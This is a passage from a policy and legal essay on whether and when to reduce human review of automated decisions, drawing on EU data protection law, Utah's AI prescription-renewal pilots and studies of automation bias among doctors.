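The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already relies on human review after an automated decision. A platform may remove a post automatically, but qualified staff must be involved if the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt whether this is enough to correct errors or prevent harm, which may already have happened by then. A benefits office could reduce such harm by accepting appeals over the phone and continuing existing payments until a person decided the appeal.

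### Accountability

Lazcoz and de Hert think the usual focus on the individual's rights neglects the organisation making the decision. In 1992 the Commission warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to apparently objective software and so abdicate responsibility. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore treat human intervention as part of an accountability procedure. Under the GDPR, an organisation must comply with the rules and be able to show that it does. The people who intervene in its decisions help it do both.

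The procedure uses a data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation describes a planned use of personal data, its risks and the measures against them. The benefits agency would record who reviews refusals, at what stage and with what authority. It would then keep checking whether the reviewers made decisions fairer or more accurate. Lazcoz and de Hert insist on examining many decisions together, because nobody can tell from a single approval whether an official agreed with the system or simply trusted it.

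If the reviewers contributed nothing, the agency would have to try another way of combining people and software. If no combination worked, the decisions would count as solely automated, and the GDPR would prohibit them unless an exception applied. Lobel would treat useless review as a reason to remove the human, whereas for Lazcoz and de Hert it may be a reason to stop the automation.

Their support for human intervention is conditional, however. They endorse trial and error, and conclude that if meaningful intervention proves impossible, the law should find better remedies. They also acknowledge that impact assessments are mainly self-assessments, so an agency that wanted to keep its software could rate its reviewers too generously.

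The main weakness of the accountability argument for routine review is that the organisation is responsible whether or not an official reads each file. A ministry can answer for an automated refusal in court or before parliament. It needs people who understand the system and can justify its use, but they don't have to approve every decision.

A human reviewer can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that the human in the loop can shield the company that created the AI from liability. American defendants have long blamed human error to reduce or defeat claims for damages, and a human supervisor gives them more chances to do so. Companies can also use contracts to limit their own liability and make customers supervise products that they don't understand. Courts may then never properly examine whether the product was safe.

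Tschider would move liability to the "humans outside the loop", the people who choose the data and who design, train, test and manage the system. She proposes a statute that combines regulation with a right for injured people to sue. On her account, people remain responsible even when the system makes the individual decision, because their choices produced it.

Ending human review wouldn't bring this about by itself. The developer's contracts would still limit its liability, and an injured person would still have to trace the harm through opaque software. These obstacles matter especially in medicine, including in Utah's pilots, where a mistake can injure a patient. Tschider also writes about American liability law, whereas a person wrongly refused a benefit by an agency will more often need an administrative appeal than a damages claim. Drafters of sunset clauses can still draw a rule from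 her article. Before the reviewer leaves, the law should name who will answer for the system's mistakes and make sure that they can pay.

### Trusting systems nobody has seen

A legislature that enacts a performance-triggered sunset agrees to trust whichever system first meets the threshold. Its members can't examine that system and may have quite different software in mind. Lazcoz and de Hert raise a similar concern, though not about sunset clauses. They prefer incremental changes in regulation to grand schemes because knowledge is limited.

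Suppose the legislature had in mind software that compares a claimant's income with a fixed limit. Ten years later, the ministry buys a system that studies people's spending to work out whether they live with a partner. It might be right 99% of the time and pass the assessment easily, but the legislature never debated whether the state should examine people's spending to decide their benefits. As Lazcoz and de Hert note, an accurate output can still be unfair or violate fundamental rights. Governments and public bodies have trusted software too readily before, as in Britain's Horizon and Australia's Robodebt scandals.

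But a permanent duty of human review also commits the legislature to something it hasn't seen, because nobody knows whether officials in 2040 will be able to check the systems then in use. Legislators also set safety standards for products that don't exist yet, and a new car that meets them can go on sale without a vote in parliament. The objection is strongest against a broad clause that covers any future system, and much weaker against one that covers a single task, one kind of software and the data it may use.

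EU law contains a limited version of the same caution. A company may process personal data for its own "legitimate interests" if the individual's rights and interests don't outweigh them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that national law can't definitively settle that balance in advance. A benefits agency would normally rely on a different legal basis, so the ruling wouldn't stop the benefits clause.

### Refusing a benefit and sorting the post

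In the agency's post room, software might read incoming letters and send each one to the right team. When it makes a mistake, somebody forwards the letter and it arrives late. Nobody's dignity is at stake, and Article 22 would not normally apply because the sorting has no legal or similarly significant effect. Accuracy and cost are almost all that matter, so a good test is enough to decide whether staff need to check every letter.

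Calling a task "sorting" doesn't guarantee this, though. The software might discard a letter containing an appeal as junk on the last day for appealing. Or it might sort claims by risk of fraud, and officials might then refuse nearly all the claims it rates as high-risk. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the sorting would then be very close to the decision itself.

However accurate a system is, a claimant who is refused a benefit needs access to somebody who can change the outcome, and the agency must answer for the refusal. These arguments from contestation and accountability don't show that an official must read every refusal before it goes out. That requirement needs a further reason, such as a claimant who can't realistically appeal because of severe dementia, or a family that would lose its home before anyone heard the case.

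The value of human review also depends on the type of rule. An official adds little to a refusal based on an undisputed date of birth. Deciding whether someone had a good reason to leave a job takes judgement, and often facts that aren't in the file. The law could end routine review for the first kind of refusal and keep it for the second. An official would then see the carer's claim before the refusal went out, but this would help her only if the official also had to ask why she had resigned.

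## The case for reducing oversight in reversible stages, and Utah's medical pilots

The middle position is to reduce human review in stages, with a clause for reinstating it. Officials in the benefits office would check fewer refusals as the system's record grew, and would go back to reading every refusal before it was issued if, say, successful appeals doubled.

Before moving to a sample, officials would read every refusal within a week after the system sends it. This takes as long as reading them in advance, so the office would save no wages until it started sampling, but it would learn how the system performs when its letters go straight to claimants. A claimant whom the system wrongly refused would wait about a week for a correction and wouldn't have to appeal.

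Supporters of reducing oversight in reversible stages can agree with Lobel that a system's good record should count in its favor, and with Lazcoz and de Hert that the law should proceed by trial and error. California's permits for driverless trucks already work similarly, requiring developers to test with a driver before testing without one. The approach only makes sense if officials can judge from the results of one stage whether the next is safe, and if they are able and willing to return to an earlier stage.

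### Green's institutional oversight

A staged reduction starts from full human review and assumes that the reviewers are useful. Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. He concludes that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because having a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame a junior official.

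Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the human role it proposes will work. It couldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or can't be trusted, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish the justification, and it couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

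In the benefits office, the ministry could give officials 500 old case files, plant a wrong refusal in 25 of them, and count how many the officials caught. If they caught only five, the ministry could hardly present them to the public as a safeguard, and would have to redesign their job or give up the system. Lazcoz and de Hert also want agencies to examine whether reviewers contribute anything, but their proposal relies largely on agencies assessing themselves, whereas Green requires outside approval.

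Green doesn't want governments to depend on algorithms alone, and he doesn't propose a timetable for reducing human oversight. His check comes before the system starts work. A legislature could require it again at each later stage, so an agency that wanted to move from full review to a 10% sample would have to justify the sample and get approval again.

Some of the evidence Green wants is hard to get before a system is in use. Officials who know they're taking part in a test will probably read more carefully than they do after months on the job. A pilot in which humans review every real decision gives better evidence, but the agency has to start using the system to get it. That is a good argument for reducing oversight in stages, provided the agency studies its reviewers as well as its software.

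### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Utah has the most complete current example of this approach. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. For medical pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change.

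The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made its first clinical agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Despite its title, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a final agreement, which the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. In the attached proposal, Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions for long-term conditions by asking a standard set of questions, or without contacting the patient. It adds that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

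A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the system authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated or worrying cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

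The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician checks every renewal decision before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians check every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the system passed to a human.

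In the first two phases, the physicians judge the final answer and also whether the system took an accurate medication history, screened properly for drug interactions and asked good questions about symptoms. These checks are useful because a system can reach the right answer by luck. For example, it might correctly renew a blood pressure drug without asking about dizziness, and that omission would matter for the next patient.

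### 250 patients or 250 per drug group

In January 2026 the press gave a different account of the first phase. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the same number for each class of drug. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum that March, refers to the first 250 patients.

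The article matches the agreement as signed. According to its FAQ, the office has since changed the rule, so each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The press reports therefore describe the newer rule.

The change makes the first phase considerably longer. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the medication groups follow those classes, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The change also prevents a good record with one kind of drug from counting towards another. Under the original rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients might have wanted blood pressure tablets, and the system would then have started renewing antidepressants without prior review.

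Another weakness of the signed agreement was that it tied each phase to a number of patients without expressly requiring the office to approve the move between phases. On its wording, a system with a mediocre record could have reached its 251st patient and continued with less supervision. The office now says that it must approve the move from the first phase to the second. This is an improvement, because the number of cases alone doesn't show how well the system performed.

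### Benchmarks and pass marks

In the first phase, Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed.

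The agreement sets no numerical pass mark for any of these measures. Doctronic has to report its agreement rate, for example, but there is no indication of whether 99%, 95% or 85% would be good enough. Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. A high approval rate could mean that most patients needed a straightforward renewal, or that the system approved renewals too readily. And a patient may be very satisfied with getting a drug quickly even when a doctor would have stopped it.

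The state's later agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, is much more precise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and above 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. It moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both thresholds.

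It makes sense for the mark to rise in the second phase, when a mistaken renewal may reach the patient before a physician sees it. Fixed marks also stop the office from quietly accepting 93% because the pilot has become popular, or demanding 99.9% because a newspaper has attacked it. Samples of this size can easily miss rare but serious mistakes, but the public can at least see what the company had to achieve.

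### A one-year waiver

Utah reduces oversight of Doctronic in stages based on its performance, but only under a temporary waiver. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature, so the original term ended in October 2026. Once the waiver lapses, the ordinary law applies again and the system can no longer authorise renewals. If nobody acted, a licensed prescriber would again have to authorise renewals for patients whose renewals had been getting only occasional checks.

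One year is short for three phases, and Becker's Hospital Review dates the start of the service to December 2025, which left about ten months. A company that spends most of that time in the first phase pays physicians to check everything and gets little in return, so it has a reason to push for the next phase. The office says a missed benchmark "stops the advance", however close the deadline is.

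An extension can ease the pressure. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's FAQ says the office may grant up to two. The FAQ also says that the Doctronic pilot can continue only if the office decides to let it.

The state can terminate the agreement at any time during the year, for any reason, and the company has no right to a licence or a continued exemption as compensation. But termination is a drastic step, especially if thousands of patients rely on the service. An office worried about one group of drugs might prefer to bring back advance review for that group alone.

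The agreement allows the office to restore full review, because Doctronic must follow any further safeguards the office prescribes. But no clause requires Doctronic to return from sampling to full review if the agreement rate falls below a stated figure or pharmacists start raising more concerns. If the company breaks its obligations, the office may ask for a plan to correct the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. Officials decide whether to take any steps between requesting a plan and ending the agreement.

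### What the first results show

The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that physicians agreed with the system in most cases. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases, the system requested more information, such as a laboratory test. Physicians considered this caution appropriate 69% of the time and excessive 31%.

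Out of every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. It would hold back the other 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Those 87 patients face a delay, while some of the 65 might have received a drug they shouldn't have been taking.

Advance review stopped those 65 renewals from going straight to the pharmacy. If 65 similar renewals came up in the third phase, physicians checking a random 5% to 10% would see between three and seven of them. The patients in the other 60 or so cases would depend on a pharmacist to notice any problem.

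How bad that would be depends on what the disagreements were about. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring, but they are the company's own and cover only the first months. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

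Doctronic's 91% would have fallen well short of the mark the state set for Legion, though the comparison isn't exact because Legion handles a much narrower list of drugs. Doctronic had earlier given the state a higher figure from its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That study covered different patients with different problems, so a legislature that had used it to set a trigger would have learned little about renewals.

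A 91% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree with each other. The system would be doing about as well as a colleague if two doctors disagreed on nine of the same 100 requests, but much worse if they disagreed on only one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now calls for companies to publish this comparison every quarter. They should also disclose the pilot's current phase, the date of each phase change and the results that justified it.

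Even with that baseline, the state can't determine from agreement rates whether the system is better than doctors. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Politico that it was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. If he were right, the system would sometimes disagree with physicians because the physicians were wrong, and those cases would count against it in the pilot. To find out who was right, the state would need to have independent doctors examine the disagreements, or to track what happened to the patients.

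Agreement can also hide mistakes. If a patient's clinic had recorded failing kidneys but neither the AI nor the reviewing physician could see that record, they might agree on a dangerous renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' electronic health records, and compared the advantages of access with the information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the service is acceptable, but review by a physician who lacks the same information as the system is a poor way to discover what both are missing.

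The benefits are less clear so far than the agreement rates. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. If faster renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, the delay from human review would be a serious drawback. But the office said in its three-month update that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

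Origo reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. If so, Doctronic had been in the first phase for nine or ten months. By then Utah had learned something about how the system performs under full review, but nothing from this pilot about what happens when review is reduced.

### The licensing board's request

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended suspending the programme immediately while the board and the state discussed it. They worried that the system would authorise refills without the clinical oversight that patients need, and warned against letting financial motives override the duty to protect patients.

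The complaint about consultation was strong. In its proposal, Doctronic had presented the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn from experience, and had promised to share the benchmark results with it. Officials asked several medical professionals to review the plan before launch and adopted many of their suggestions. But the board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had no say in the first decision to let software do part of doctors' work.

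The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every renewal. They said Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. They also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting, and invited the board to review the data with them.

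This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since full review limited the danger to patients at the time, but it did less to address the worry about what came next. The agreement had no numerical safety benchmarks, so the AI office would have to decide for itself what counted as consistent safety. The office's legal objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it may still find it awkward to stop a product, even though the state said it had no interest in any company's finances.

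Under Green's test, the argument would have happened earlier. Green writes about algorithms that governments use themselves, but the same steps could apply to a private service like the one Utah was permitting. The state had a written proposal and expert comments before it signed the agreement. The test would also have required it to publish evidence that Doctronic's reviewing physicians could catch the system's mistakes, and then to win public approval before the first patient used the system. The board's objections would have arrived in time to change the agreement.

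The state changed the pilot anyway, removing the drug list's entries for flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The board set up a working group that now meets regularly with the AI office and discusses new proposals. The office also says that outside evaluators will examine new applications. Stevens (2026) reported this change in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

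The pilot may also lead to riskier work than renewals. Doctronic's founders told Fortune in January that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Nine months later, Utah allowed another company to do something similar for acne.

A sandbox is partly meant to find out what else a system can safely do, so expansion isn't a failure in itself. Expansion becomes a problem when it relies on success at an easy task as evidence about a harder one. For example, renewing a prescription means checking whether a doctor's earlier decision still holds, while prescribing a drug for the first time means working out what is wrong with the patient.

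### The pilots of October 2026

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more medical pilots. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to patients who have no existing prescription. August AI renews medicines for adults with stable long-term conditions. Expect Fitness draws up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises the agreements, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how oversight will decrease. The table compares the new pilots with the two earlier ones.

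| Company | Full review in advance | Later review | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 1,000 patients afterwards, then 5–10% monthly | The AI office approves the move to phase two |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests afterwards, then monthly random samples | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% monthly | A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews |
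| August AI | All renewals in the initial phase | Review after the fact in later phases | Written approval from regulators |
| Expect Fitness | All plans in the initial phase | Less review in later phases | Written approval from regulators |

Among the pilots that state a number for their first phase, Nolla's is the shortest, although its system has the most to decide. A patient scans their face, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment based on the score and the patient's medical history. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends the arrangement as low-risk. The app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

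His argument fits the office's rule of demanding more evidence where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. Soreness from the cream usually heals, but software that mistakes another skin condition for acne could also delay the right treatment. Reviewers therefore have reason to check the diagnosis carefully in the early cases.

Nolla's first 100 patients may get closer attention than Doctronic's did. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, a reprinted news agency story, reports that Nolla's agreement requires two physicians to approve each prescription during an initial four-week stage. HealthDay mentions only one physician. If Utah does require two, it requires as many people to approve an acne cream as the AI Act does for a biometric match.

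The licensing board's role is a more important change. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the prescription reviews. Doctronic's own medical staff supply much of the evidence on whether its software is ready for less supervision. Most are no doubt honest, but they work for a business that gains if they agree with the software. An outside overseer can review the same disagreements without that interest.

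August AI and Expect Fitness have the clearest safeguard. Neither may reduce human oversight without written approval from regulators, so clinicians keep reviewing if an official is unavailable or can't interpret the data. This may delay a good system, but the delay seems a minor drawback for pilots with a few hundred patients. The written approval also leaves a record of who thought the evidence was sufficient.

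John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to the pilots in principle. He told the Los Angeles Times, as HealthDay reports, that AI tools can help doctors but shouldn't practise medicine on their own, and that if they do, the law must hold them to very high standards. He doubts the tools can meet those standards. Supporters of the pilots point to the cost of seeing a doctor. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, and up to $50 more for specially mixed medicines. A visit to a dermatologist usually costs between $150 and $300, and a patient who can't afford it may not see a doctor at all.

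Utah plans to go further and has made agreements with two large health systems for future pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) identifies them as Intermountain and University of Utah Health. Hospitals have medical records and specialists on site, so they could examine a system's mistakes much more thoroughly than a phone app can.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

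Suppose Doctronic's system renews a blood thinner for a patient who has begun to bleed internally. The patient can still sue, because the agreement waives only certain enforcement by state regulators and does not change injured people's legal remedies. Doctronic must also cover the AI office and the licensing division against claims arising from the pilot, so most of the financial risk stays with the company.

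A right to sue is worth little if the company can't pay. The office says companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and may not use their terms of service to disclaim liability broadly. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, requires adequate financial resources but doesn't mention malpractice insurance. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company took out a policy anyway, which holds its system to the same standard as a physician.

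Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, even in the later phases, when that doctor may never have seen it. The AI office says this guarantees that an accountable professional stands behind each order, and that licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. Yet in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The promise covers doctors who rely on the AI and don't deal directly with the patient.

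The promise is reasonable because, without it, the doctor could lose a licence over a decision the software made. This is the problem Htin describes, in which people are blamed for systems they can't supervise. But if the doctor isn't answerable to the licensing division for the renewal, the name on the prescription gives the patient somebody to contact and perhaps sue, but doesn't show that a doctor has exercised any judgement.

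The patient's best evidence may come from the system's records. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review, so a lawyer could check whether the AI asked about bleeding and what the patient answered. Tschider's worry that injured people can't trace harm through opaque software would then be less serious, at least for simple mistakes. If the AI never asked about bleeding, the log would show a fault in the company's product, and Doctronic would find it hard to blame a physician who had never seen the case.

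## Whether human review catches enough errors to be worth keeping

An official who reviews a refusal can miss the system's mistake or overturn a correct refusal. A legislature deciding whether to keep human review needs to know how often each happens, but Utah's agreement rates don't show this.

### The break-even rule

Call the system's error rate *p*, the share of its errors that reviewers catch *d*, and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn *f*. For each decision they review, reviewers remove *p* × *d* errors on average and add (1 − *p*) × *f*. Review reduces the total number of errors only if it removes more than it adds, which works out as:

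*p* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose officials overturn 50% of the wrong refusals they review and 1% of the right ones. At these illustrative rates, review corrects more errors than it introduces only if more than 0.01 / 0.51, or just under 2%, of the refusals are wrong.

| System's error rate | Wrong refusals | Errors caught | Errors created | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 95 | 155 fewer |
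| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 2 fewer |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 49 more |
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 100 | 90 more |

Officials do the same amount of work in every row. At 20 minutes a file, they would spend more than 3,300 hours on review. If the system's error rate were 2%, their review would reduce the total number of errors by two.

The rule treats both mistakes as equally bad, but few people would. A claimant who is wrongly refused may be unable to pay the rent, while a wrong overturn means the state pays somebody who isn't entitled to the money. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong overturn, the break-even point becomes *f* / (10*d* + *f*), or about 0.2%. Review would then be well worth having at an error rate of 1%, because the 50 errors caught would count for 500 and the errors created for 99. The ratio depends on how much a legislature cares about hardship compared with public money,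 so no technical test can supply it.

The benefits clause ends full review at an error rate of 1%, regardless of any of this. Because that rate covers all claims, the system could pass with 49 of 1,000 refusals wrong. The officials in the illustration would catch about 25 of those and create about ten new errors. The clause would therefore reduce their review while it was still doing more good than harm, even if both kinds of mistake mattered equally.

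The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *f* to *d*. An official who barely reads the files, catching 5% of errors (*d*) and wrongly overturning 0.1% of correct refusals (*f*), has the same break-even point as one who catches 50% and overturns 1%. But if 500 of 10,000 refusals were wrong, the first official would catch 25 of them and the second 250. The rule can show that review does more good than harm, but the office still has to decide whether review is worth the wages and whether somebody could do it much better.

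### Experiments with people and AI together

The best-known summary of the evidence is now mostly of historical interest. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, according to MIT Sloan. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare very different tasks.

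People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better. Where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

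This weakens the case for keeping human review after a system passes its assessment, because a system that passes a demanding test will often be better than its reviewers. But an official can ask a claimant why she left her job, while someone judging a hotel review can't question the person who wrote it. The averages also don't give extra weight to the more harmful kind of mistake, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

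AI has improved a great deal since those experiments. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which produces text or other content. Almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier review, but the pattern is the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35.

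The second figure is less certain because it comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons in which researchers also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. But two reviews with almost no experiments in common have found that adding a person to a system that outperforms them tends to reduce accuracy, so it isn't safe to assume that the problem has gone away with newer AI.

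In the update, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from the AI when its output came with an explanation. The 2024 review had found no significant effect from either, though only three of its experiments divided the work in advance. The update's findings are associations, so other differences between the experiments may explain them. Still, the finding about dividing tasks lends some support to the division of labour that Binns describes, in which people attend to individual circumstances.

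### Automation bias among doctors

Medicine has the most direct evidence on whether reviewers catch a system's errors, because researchers can plant errors and count how many reviewers miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

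Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

These percentages give a rough idea of *d* and *f*. The very experienced radiologists overcame 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but wrongly rated 17.7% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so their break-even point would be about 28%. For the inexperienced group it would be about 51%, and a system wrong that often should not be used in a hospital. These figures exaggerate the problem, because a wrong rating can be a neighbouring category that makes little difference to the patient. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system that had passed a serious test. Even so, the experts lost a striking amount of accuracy on their own kind of work.

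Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

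No group worked without AI, so the trial measures the damage from bad advice but can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI advice at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, which did have a baseline. The accuracy of its 223 health professionals fell significantly below that baseline when they received wrong AI advice.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of failing to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with access to a language model to physicians with only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial's 50 participants scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Reviewers may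 therefore resist correct advice as well as defer to wrong advice, and making them more sceptical won't fix both problems.

Some reviewers do much better. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected it in the rest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks that matched their jobs.

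Some findings about careless online workers therefore shouldn't be applied to trained officials. But expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. The bias still affected radiologists reading mammograms, a task close to their jobs, and the physicians in Pakistan, who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

Reviewers' expertise matters when staffing human review. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee doctors, found that more advanced training protected strongly against automation bias. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. So the people AI helps most may also be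 the worst at catching its mistakes. An agency that replaced senior officials with cheaper junior ones because the software now did the hard part would weaken its review.

### When errors become rare

Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first case of the day, whereas loss of vigilance builds up over time, as a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong stops looking hard. The EDPS calls loss of vigilance a well-documented problem in supervising automated systems and points out that rare errors cause it, though they sound reassuring.

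If the system's error rate were 5%, an official who reads 24 files a day would see about one wrong refusal a day. At 0.5%, the official would see one about every eight working days. Reviewers may also lose the skill to decide cases themselves.

Improving the system can therefore make its reviewers worse. Suppose the officials in the illustration began catching only 20% of errors and still wrongly overturned 1% of correct refusals. Their break-even point would rise from about 2% to nearly 5%, even as the system's error rate fell. This is one of the better arguments for a performance-triggered sunset. A legislature that tested reviewers while the system was making many mistakes, and assumed the reviewers would stay as good, would keep review for too long.

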